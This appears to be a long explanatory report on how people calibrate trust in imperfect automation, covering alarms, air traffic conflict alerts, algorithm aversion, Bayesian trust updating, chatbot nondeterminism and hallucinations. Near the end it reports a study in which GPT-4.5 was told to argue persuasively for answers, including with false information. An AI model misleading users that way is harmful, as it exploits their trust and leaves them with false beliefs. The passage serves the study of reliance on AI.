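The most likely reason is that they have other work to do. Schuler reports that Wickens and Dixon found that people with a poor aid protected their other task. The drone pilots did the same: their flying and their reports on targets hardly suffered in any group, but busy pilots with a 60% reliable alarm missed about half of the system failures. Even a bad alarm seems to offer some relief from watching the gauges, and a busy person may accept that relief without realising how many failures they miss as a result.

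The 70% figure has become a popular rule of thumb, but the evidence for it is thin. Rein and colleagues re-examined it for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wanted to know whether a program called Conflict Probe was accurate enough to put on the main radar display. The program predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, and controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts. The team dropped seven of the original studies, mostly because they lacked a suitable comparison with unaided work, and added three others. They also measured the size of each effect, whereas Wickens and Dixon had recorded only whether it was statistically significant.

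The new line crossed zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only 2 of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the gauge experiment with 32 students. Without those two studies, the crossing point could not be calculated. In one visual search experiment, an aid that was right only 67% of the time helped people greatly.

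A miss-prone alarm can also help when its reliability is slightly below 70%. In *Operators׳ adaptation to imperfect automation*, four groups monitored a system using miss-prone alarms with reliabilities from 68.75% to 93.75%, and all four did better than a group with no alarm. But the group with the least reliable alarm had to pay more attention to the monitoring and did relatively worse on another task. Whether that alarm was better than none depends on how much the other task matters.

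Overall reliability is a poor measure of an alarm when danger is rare. In the example of 10,000 situations, the alarm is right 95% of the time, but a broken alarm that never sounds would be right 99% of the time, because 99% of the situations are safe. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with Conflict Probe. When they gave the program credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored, it passed, with reliability above the whole confidence interval for the crossing point, but without that credit it fell below the whole interval and failed.

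How well people do a task without an aid probably matters more than whether the aid is right 65% or 75% of the time, so neither figure is enough reason to reject or approve it. The drone pilots noticed 92% of failures unaided even when they were busy, so an alarm that was right 60% of the time could do little to help them. The same alarm might help a great deal with a task that people do badly.

People also fail to get the full benefit of good aids. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. They compared people's accuracy with the predictions of seven models of how a person might combine their own judgment with the aid's, ranging from ideal weighting of the evidence to settling every disagreement by tossing a coin. Accuracy was closest to the predictions of the two least efficient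 models.

### Crying wolf in air traffic control

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people ignore true alarms, or respond to them late, because so many earlier ones were false. Its strength depends partly on whether people can check if an alarm is true. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) with a simulated chemical plant, in which the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. When few alarms were true and participants could not check them, they ignored many. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. They again ignored alarms when their other task became more demanding.

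Air traffic controllers can usually check a conflict alert by looking at the radar screen. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts make controllers complacent. They used radar records of 497 alerts at five US facilities, 47% of which were false. They found that facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true alerts. They also found no link between false alerts and how often aircraft came too close.

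They found instead that controllers had often acted before the alert. In the laboratory, a student pilot flying a drone needs the alarm to know that a gauge has moved, but watching for conflicts is a controller's main job. Controllers have often noticed a conflict by the time the alert comes, so the alert's errors have less effect on what they do.

An alert can also be true but useless. Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 US facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in centres that handle cruising aircraft and 44% of those at airports and in the surrounding airspace. None of these unanswered alerts led to a loss of the required separation. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert 67% of the time. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, meaning they gave the controller no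 useful information. This is compatible with the lower figure of 47%, which counts only false alerts.

Neither study rules out a cry-wolf effect in the rare cases that matter most. A sample of a few hundred alerts would be unlikely to include an accident, and a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a small effect. The FAA had asked for the nuisance-alert study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. In both cases, controllers seemed not to have noticed an alert or not to have responded properly. US accident investigators had reached similar conclusions about 11 accidents they investigated between 2002 and 2006. False alarms may not have caused these failures, since a controller can overlook an alert for other reasons.

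Some alarms are false much more often than those in the American study. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months from a control system for high-altitude traffic in West Africa. Experts judged 313 of them false. A controller there could ignore every alert and almost never be wrong, so it would be risky to assume that the American result applies.

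People who cannot stand an alarm may also find a way to silence it. In the 1990s, accident investigators found that someone at an American facility had covered the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. To make this less tempting, Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended a kind of snooze button that would let a controller silence an alert, which would return if the situation met further criteria. This is safer than suppressing doubtful warnings before anyone sees them, as the developers of the self-driving car in the 2018 Tempe crash did.

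They also recommended alerts that become more conspicuous as urgency increases. The evidence for such graded alarms is mixed. Wickens and Colcombe tested a version of the traffic alarm with an intermediate "maybe" level on pilots and found no overall advantage over a simple alarm. In their first experiment, the extra level made pilots respond faster to conflicts when the steering was easy, but slower when it was hard.

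## Decision aids in the laboratory: what one visible mistake does to trust

A decision aid recommends an answer, and a person decides whether to follow it. In the laboratory, researchers can choose how often an aid errs and on which cases, then measure how its errors affect trust. Participants usually have fewer tasks to handle at once than the drone pilots did, so when they stop following an aid, the most likely reason is their opinion of it.

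### Soldiers in photographs

For *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students judged whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer for each photograph. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err.

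Such an explanation might be that a shadow can look like a person. This could help in the same way as knowing about the month-end payroll bug, because the user would know which pictures to check. But the explanations also raised trust in aids that didn't deserve it, so the students can't have been using them only to separate good advice from bad.

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) asked whether it matters which mistakes people see. Their participants also looked for targets with an aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed it. They also lowered their own threshold for reporting a target and performed worse overall.

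In the second experiment, some aids erred only on difficult trials and others on both easy and difficult ones, and the errors were either misses or false alarms. The errors on easy trials again did the damage. Misses and false alarms had similar effects, whereas false alarms did more harm in the gauge experiment with 32 students.

### Betting against the better forecaster

Statistical formulas usually predict human behaviour better than people do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Yet *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, mentions a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors.

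Dietvorst and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion. They ran five studies with about 2,400 people to find out whether seeing an algorithm err contributes to it. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details to predict how each applicant had later ranked among classmates, as a percentile. A statistical model predicted the same rankings from the same details.

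One group saw how the model's forecasts for 15 applicants turned out, a second saw how their own turned out, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result earned a dollar.

The model would have earned people more than their own forecasts in every group, with an average of $1.78 compared with $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, while people who had seen their own results were not significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

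The effect persisted when the researchers changed the pay rule, and when they asked people to rank US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task on which the human forecasts were off by about 8 places and the model's by about 4. It also persisted when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so vanity can't be the whole reason. Vanity may still be part of it, since people bet on the model more readily when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own.

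Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

These people saw far more than one mistake. The earnings imply that the model came within five percentiles only 18% of the time, so someone who watched 15 forecasts would have seen about 12 miss that target. The researchers also asked participants in the first study how often they thought each forecaster would hit it:

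| What people had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual rate* | *18%* | *14%* |

People who saw only the model's forecasts lowered their estimate of its accuracy by 19 points, which brought the estimate closer to the truth. Their mistake was to hardly lower their estimate of their own accuracy, even though the model's misses were evidence that success at business school is hard to predict from an application. They ended up rating themselves above the model.

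That doesn't explain the people who saw both and still gave the model the higher estimate. When people were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. The model apparently had to seem clearly better before they would choose it.

### How much trust should one failure cost?

Users should trust an aid somewhat less after it makes an error, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much less. Suppose a user initially considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). After *s* successes in *n* cases, the user's estimate of the probability that the next answer will be right should be (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes in a row, the estimate is 21/22, or 95.5%. If the aid then fails once, the estimate falls to 21/23, or 91.3%.

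The failure lowers the user's estimate of the aid's reliability by about four points, while the success just before it raised the estimate by only 0.2. The difference is large because the user already expected a success and so learned little from it. When the estimate is *p*, a failure should lower it *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as a success would raise it. This ratio is 4 for an aid that seems 80% reliable and 9 for one that seems 90% reliable.

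Losing trust faster than one gains it is therefore not in itself a sign of irrationality, but losing more than one should would be. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how trust changed over a memory task. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then gave them 40 pairs of images and asked which of the two they had seen before. For each pair, people answered alone, received a recommendation from an aid, gave a final answer, learned whether that answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, levels the researchers chose to stay at or above the 70% crossover.

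Trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 points after a correct one. In trials that differed only in whether the aid was right, a failure changed trust about three times as much as a success. Under Bayes' rule, the ratios for aids with these reliabilities would be roughly 2, 4 and 9. A trust rating isn't a probability, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that participants overreacted. After 40 trials, their average trust in the three aids was 57, 74 and 82, in the same order as the aids' true reliabilities and not far from them.

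Bayes' rule can't justify one part of their reactions. Among people who had first answered correctly, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if they followed it and got the answer wrong, but by 3.7 points if they ignored it, even though the aid had made the same error in both cases. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out.

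The effect of an error's severity on trust is less settled. Freel and colleagues (2025) describe some studies in which people tolerated minor errors but lost confidence irreparably after serious ones, and others in which all noticeable errors damaged trust about equally.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested an aid with a record much like the one in the Bayesian example. They trained 88 engineering students to look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, the aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check against tank levels, flow rates and other readings before accepting it. For one group, the aid diagnosed 20 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Trust had been rising, but after this one error it fell slightly below its starting level.

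Such a drop in trust can be rational, but only for someone who started with very high expectations. With a typical prior, the final estimate lies between the person's initial expectation and the aid's actual success rate, here 20 out of 21, or 95%. Trust should therefore fall below its starting level only if the person had expected the aid to be right more than 95% of the time. The students may well have expected this, because their instructors had told them that the aid's reliability was high, though not perfect, and it had made no errors during practice.

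### Expecting machines to be perfect

Many researchers think people generally start out with expectations like these. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) describes a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect a machine to perform flawlessly, so they give its errors too much weight and underestimate its reliability.

The schema is sensible for a rule-based system. If a calculator gives one wrong sum, it is broken and will presumably give the same wrong sum tomorrow. Its owner should throw it away, however many sums it got right before. But a forecasting formula can misjudge an applicant without being broken, because no formula could have predicted every applicant correctly. Someone who judges the formula by the calculator's standard will give up on it much too soon.

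Dietvorst and colleagues found expectations that fit this account. In the largest of their studies, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to predict the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states. It got 6 right. Those who had watched the model perform expected about 15, still more than double the true figure.

But the same people also had unrealistic expectations of humans. They expected a human to get 17 states exactly right, when the true figure was 2. In a smaller study with the same task, people who had seen the model perform said on average that it had done about as well as they expected. Disappointment that the model wasn't perfect probably explains part of the drop in confidence, but not why people went on to choose a human forecaster they knew was imperfect too.

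People reacted too little to an AI system's performance in an experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. The 240 participants used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers to give it a fixed accuracy on each task. After each result, participants adjusted their estimate of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

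These results are easier to reconcile with the forecasting studies if we separate belief from choice. Biswas and colleagues compared people's stated estimates with a formula. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly measured what people chose, and found that seeing the model perform reduced their use of it by more than their lower confidence could explain. A person can have a fairly realistic idea of how often an algorithm is right and still not want to depend on it.

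### Easy mistakes

The (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula treats all cases alike, so an error on an easy case lowers the estimate no more than an error on a hard one. This is unreasonable if an error on an easy case suggests that something is wrong with the aid as a whole.

Suppose that an aid is either sound or defective. A sound one is right on 98% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, and a defective one on 80% and 55%. A user who is 95% sure that the aid is sound should expect it to be right on 88% of hard cases. If it fails on a hard case, the probability that it is sound drops to 81%, and its expected accuracy on hard cases to 83%. If it fails on an easy case instead, the probability drops to 66%, and its expected accuracy on hard cases to 78%. The easy error lowers both figures more because a sound aid would rarely make it. Even a long record of success is weak evidence of how the aid will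 do on future hard cases if much of that record came from a different version of the aid or different kinds of cases.

Participants in the experiment by Madhavan and colleagues may have reasoned this way. If so, they were misled, because the aid's errors on easy trials did not indicate that it would do badly on difficult ones. Such reasoning is sound only if the tasks that are difficult for people are also difficult for the machine.

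Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, describe the abilities of modern AI systems as a jagged frontier, with surprising failures on tasks that people find easy and successes on tasks that people find hard. A silly mistake by such a system is weaker evidence about how it handles difficult work than the same mistake by a human colleague would be. A user who generalises from it may abandon the system just where it is most useful.

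Alternatively, easy errors may simply attract attention, and people may not reason about competence at all. A person can see at once that an aid has missed an obvious target, but may never find out that it missed a hidden one. *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), a study of brain activity in people watching automated agents err, favours this view. It connects easy errors with the surprise pilots feel when an autopilot does something unexpected, and with the lasting influence of the first failure a user sees.

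Yang and colleagues could partly separate the two accounts because their participants always learned whether the final answer was right, however hard the pair of images was. If people blame an aid for failing where they would have succeeded, a wrong recommendation should reduce trust more when the person had first answered correctly. Trust fell by 5.0 points in that case and by 4.2 points when the person had also been wrong. The difference is in the expected direction but only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that people see errors on easy tasks as incompetence.

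According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), a harder task can make people depend more on an aid, even when they would do better alone, but it can also lower their trust by making the aid err more often. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how visible the errors are.

### A chance of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed an explanation that depends on how people judge forecasting errors and has little to do with machines. They argued that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is slightly off, but much less about an equal difference between two bad forecasts. Someone with these preferences might choose an erratic forecaster who is occasionally exactly right over a steady one with a smaller average error. If people think their own judgment is erratic but occasionally brilliant, they will prefer it to a formula,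 especially in fields where nobody can forecast well.

The earlier studies count against a simple version of this explanation. In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked, people thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast. Even among those who thought it more likely than themselves to be perfect, 55% of people who had seen its results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. The desire for perfection may still affect choices in other tasks, but it can't be the main cause of the choices in this one.

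Participants' views of the two forecasters suggest another reason. They thought the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, and humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this would expect a human's errors to become rarer and a model's to continue at the same rate. They would be right about a fixed formula, but they couldn't infer from this who would be more accurate over the next ten forecasts, the only ones participants were paid for.

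Part of people's apparent bias in favour of humans may be a bias in favour of themselves. When participants saw their own forecasts go wrong, their confidence in themselves did not fall significantly in any of the three studies that tested it. Their confidence in a stranger did fall, from 3.1 to 2.8 on a five-point scale, after they saw the stranger's forecasts go wrong.

### When people prefer the machine

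Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the term "algorithm appreciation" for their finding that people gave more weight to the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In an investing experiment by Germann and Merkle (2023), participants had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as a financial intermediary, and mostly looked at the returns. Neither result supports the view, sometimes held, that algorithm aversion is a general dislike of algorithms.

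Appreciation and aversion are compatible if people feel the first before they see an algorithm's errors and the second afterwards. The studies by Dietvorst and colleagues fit this pattern. In the largest study, participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.8 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.9. The researchers expect people to be more willing to use an algorithm when they do not see its errors, as is often the case for a patient whose doctor consults one.

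Errors can also do harm when users don't see them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to tell truth from lies with an AI adviser's help. When the adviser was poor and they hadn't been told, they did worse than they would have alone, partly because they expected too much of AI. They recovered once the researchers disclosed how good the adviser was. A good adviser helped them whether or not they knew its quality.

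People therefore tend to trust an untested aid too much, and may trust it too little once they have seen it fail. Which error they make depends heavily on how quickly they find out about the aid's mistakes. An admissions officer may wait two years to learn how an applicant turned out, and until then has no reason to lose confidence in the formula.

### Winning trust back

One way to get people to use an algorithm again is to let them change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* likewise summarises research in which people trusted adjustable systems more than fixed ones.

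Letting people adjust a model's forecasts will often make those forecasts worse, since people forecast less accurately than the model. If they can make only small changes, though, the damage is also small, and an adjusted forecast from a good model may still be more accurate than one a person makes unaided. The method suits numerical forecasts, which a person can raise or lower slightly. It is less clear what a small adjustment would be when an aid is used to detect whether a soldier is in a picture.

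Another approach is to change how people interpret errors. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) argue that people are reluctant to trust an algorithm that errs, but that the same errors can increase trust and use if people see them as opportunities for the algorithm to learn. This addresses the belief that only humans learn from their mistakes. Presenting errors this way is honest only if the system does learn from them, and a program that its developers update twice a year will not learn from an error right away.

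The soldier experiment raises a similar concern about explaining errors. An explanation that increases trust in good and bad aids alike makes people use an aid more without making them better at using it. Disclosing the aid's success rate seems safer, because it lowers trust in a poor aid. But users still have to work out which answers are wrong, which is also why designers would like chatbots to state how uncertain they are about each answer.

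Good performance alone repairs trust slowly. Reichenbach and colleagues gave another group of students a wrong diagnosis at the start. The students' trust fell sharply and had not recovered after five correct diagnoses. It rose slowly over the next ten but never reached the level of the group that had not yet seen a failure. A second failure at the end of the session lowered it again, though by less than the first.

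Catching other people's mistakes may not increase trust much. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a university timetable with an adviser in an online simulation. Some advisers worked alone, some could ask an AI assistant to check the plan, and some had an assistant that monitored them automatically. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, but the error was always corrected before the timetable was final.

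People trusted an adviser less after such a mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again, even though they got a valid timetable. Catching the mistake did not make them trust the AI assistant more. Trust in the adviser fell least when the assistant monitored automatically, but the differences between the arrangements were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues also cite Han and Ko (2025), who found that a conspicuous error sharply reduced trust and that later corrections partly restored it.

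When a system does many jobs, a loss of trust in one can spread to the rest. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a person whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though its accuracy differed from task to task. The quality of an assistant's grammar corrections could therefore lead someone to trust its travel advice too little or too much. The researchers also describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which one poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

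Restoring trust isn't always the right aim. Reichenbach and colleagues ended every session with a wrong diagnosis to see who would accept it. Of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail, 9 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail at the start. In the long sessions, students who had seen the early failure had also opened 97% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. The instructors had told all the students to check every diagnosis, but this warning did not have the same effect as seeing the aid fail.

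Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those 5 seem to have looked at the numbers without taking them in.

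## Chatbots: different answers to one question, and wrong answers that are believed

Someone who asks a chatbot the same question twice may get two different answers. If the answers contradict each other, the user knows that at least one is wrong. The payroll clerk had no such warning, because the same wrong figure appeared every time. But people often ask a chatbot only once, and a false answer may read as well as a true one.

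### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

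The conversion uses the softmax formula. A token with score *s* gets the probability *e*^(*s*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores, so the model picks the highest-scoring token more often.

Suppose a weak model has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and only two tokens have a realistic chance. "Sydney" scores 2.0, and "Canberra", the right answer, scores 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives *e*^2.0 = 7.39 for Sydney and *e*^1.5 = 4.48 for Canberra, which add up to 11.87. Sydney's probability is therefore 7.39/11.87, or 62%, and Canberra's is 38%. At a temperature of 0.5 the scores double to 4.0 and 3.0, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

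| Temperature | Sydney | Canberra | Chance of seeing both answers in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 44% | 74% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 59% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes this model more repeatable but less accurate, because its highest-scoring token is wrong. If Canberra had the higher score, a lower temperature would improve accuracy. Lowering the temperature also makes the error harder to notice. At a temperature of 1, a user who asks three times will probably see both cities and may then look the answer up, whereas at 0 the user sees Sydney every time and has no inconsistency to prompt a check.

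In a longer answer, one different token can change everything after it, because the model computes each new set of scores from the text it has already produced. Two answers that start the same way can therefore make different claims.

At the same temperature, some models' answers vary much more than others'. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, gave models the same items repeatedly at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72% as much as different people's answers did, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38% as much, and Claude Opus's only 10%. A model that varies this little puts nearly all the probability on one response, so asking it again reveals little about whether that response is right.

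*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that a model can give high-quality but different advice on the same security question from one run to the next. This can do harm even if none of the advice is wrong, because a user may happen to get the least secure of several valid suggestions.

### Why answers vary even at temperature 0

The agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were inconsistent even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains one important reason. The lab's engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

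All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 of them placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, but the texts diverged from that point.

The underlying cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds that to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order in which they add numbers can still change the last few digits of the sum.

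Thinking Machines Lab showed that the order of the additions varies mainly because the number of requests a server handles together varies. To save time, servers process several users' requests in one batch, and the software divides up its long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A request sent at a busy moment therefore gets slightly different scores from the same request at a quiet one. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one scores higher. Engineers often blamed the chips, which run many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable sequence, but the same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

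The server is still deterministic in the strict sense, because the same set of requests would produce the same answers. But users can't see or control what other people are asking at that moment, just as Horizon's clerks couldn't see the state of their terminals.

The lab's engineers rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix, and 42 after further work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, soon adopted the method.

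According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, answers also depend on the number and version of graphics chips a system uses. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are especially sensitive because a rounding difference in an early step can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different conclusion.

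The lab's fix does not make the answers more accurate either. If the model's highest-scoring token for Feynman's birthplace had been "Boston", the repaired software would have printed that wrong answer 1,000 times.

### When people see answers conflict

A 2024 experiment examined how readers interpret conflicting answers. Researchers gave 252 people one, two or three short passages on which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They had adapted the passages from ChatGPT's output and attributed them to an assistant called Infomigo. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany.

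People who saw both countries named rated the assistant's ability lower. The effect on their understanding was less clear. Average scores on three comprehension questions were about the same whether or not the passages agreed. People who read two conflicting passages did better only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. Some said the conflict had made them think harder about the text. Conflict among three passages did not significantly improve scores, and some readers followed the majority. One of the three questions was which country had the most laureates, so a higher score partly means that people chose the right passage to believe.

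Disagreement among the passages also made people more likely to keep their own answer. When everything they read agreed, 54 of the 57 people who had first given a different answer adopted the assistant's. When one of three passages gave a different answer from the other two, 38 of 54 people adopted the majority's answer. The 38 included 11 of the 16 people who had started with the right answer when the majority's was wrong.

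A single answer can also contradict itself. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people obscure factual questions and the sometimes wrong answers of a fictional chatbot called Theta. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put the share at just under half.

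Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions had arisen by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions might have caused the difference. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) describes a later experiment in which researchers systematically varied consistency, and people again relied less on inconsistent responses, agreeing with them 62% of the time. Contradictions evidently made some people less likely to agree, but participants in both experiments still agreed with most of the self-contradictory answers.

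Some people consult several models and compare their answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams advised by two AI systems treated agreement between the systems as a strong sign of reliability. When the systems disagreed, teams switched their answer less often, 45% of the time, even when one system was right. When a team's wrong answer matched one system's, the team failed to adopt the correct advice 64.5% of the time. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports similar behaviour with panels of three AI advisers. People tended to move towards the answer of a unanimous panel. Divided panels helped people who were already right keep their answer, but did not necessarily make decisions more accurate.

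Showing people two candidate answers from one model has a related weakness. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this raised people's accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly but made no meaningful difference on questions the model had got wrong.

When two answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but the user needs other evidence, such as a source to look up, to find out which. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, particularly between runs of one model. The imaginary model answers "Sydney" most often, so Sydney would usually win a vote among its answers, and would win more often the more answers the user collected.

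### Wrong answers that people believe

Many people who use chatbots aren't wary of them, so unpredictable errors don't always erode trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how experience with hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, had affected their trust. Trust had not changed for 49%, had fallen a little for 20%, and had fallen significantly for 31%. Some of the last group hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one. Unchanged trust can be reasonable in someone who already expected errors, but these answers are self-reported, and people may behave differently.

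Trust survives partly because a well-written answer looks like a well-informed one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. When people saw the model's default explanations, they tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

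The experiment with Theta measured how this affects people's choices. Without sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, but also with wrong answers, from 78% to 83%. Links to sources worked better. Without explanations, they raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's errors often matched what people would have guessed anyway.

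Another reason is that people seldom find out that an answer was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to test how much this matters. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of these with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, the student gave a final answer and then learned the correct one.

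In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95% of the students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time, and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong. The last figure is surprisingly high, since these students had just seen it fail four times in a row and knew it was unreliable, rating how often it was incorrect at 5.6 out of 7. But they had been very unsure of their own answer to the fifth question, so they had little with which to counter a fluent argument.

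A good record also carried a risk. When an assistant that had always been right argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded students 96% of the time. They had good reason to trust it, and nothing in the argument itself seems to have made them suspicious.

In the second experiment, students were no longer told the correct answers. Across the experiments, people who received feedback followed an assistant with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the difference disappeared, and people if anything followed the always-wrong assistant more often (48% compared with 38%). Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. This fits the laboratory findings on algorithm aversion, which appeared after people had seen an algorithm's mistakes.

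Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to argue for falsehoods, so these figures probably overstate how persuasive their accidental errors are. But people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and the results of dietary or career advice may take years to appear and may never be separable from other causes. For such questions, the experiments without feedback are more realistic.

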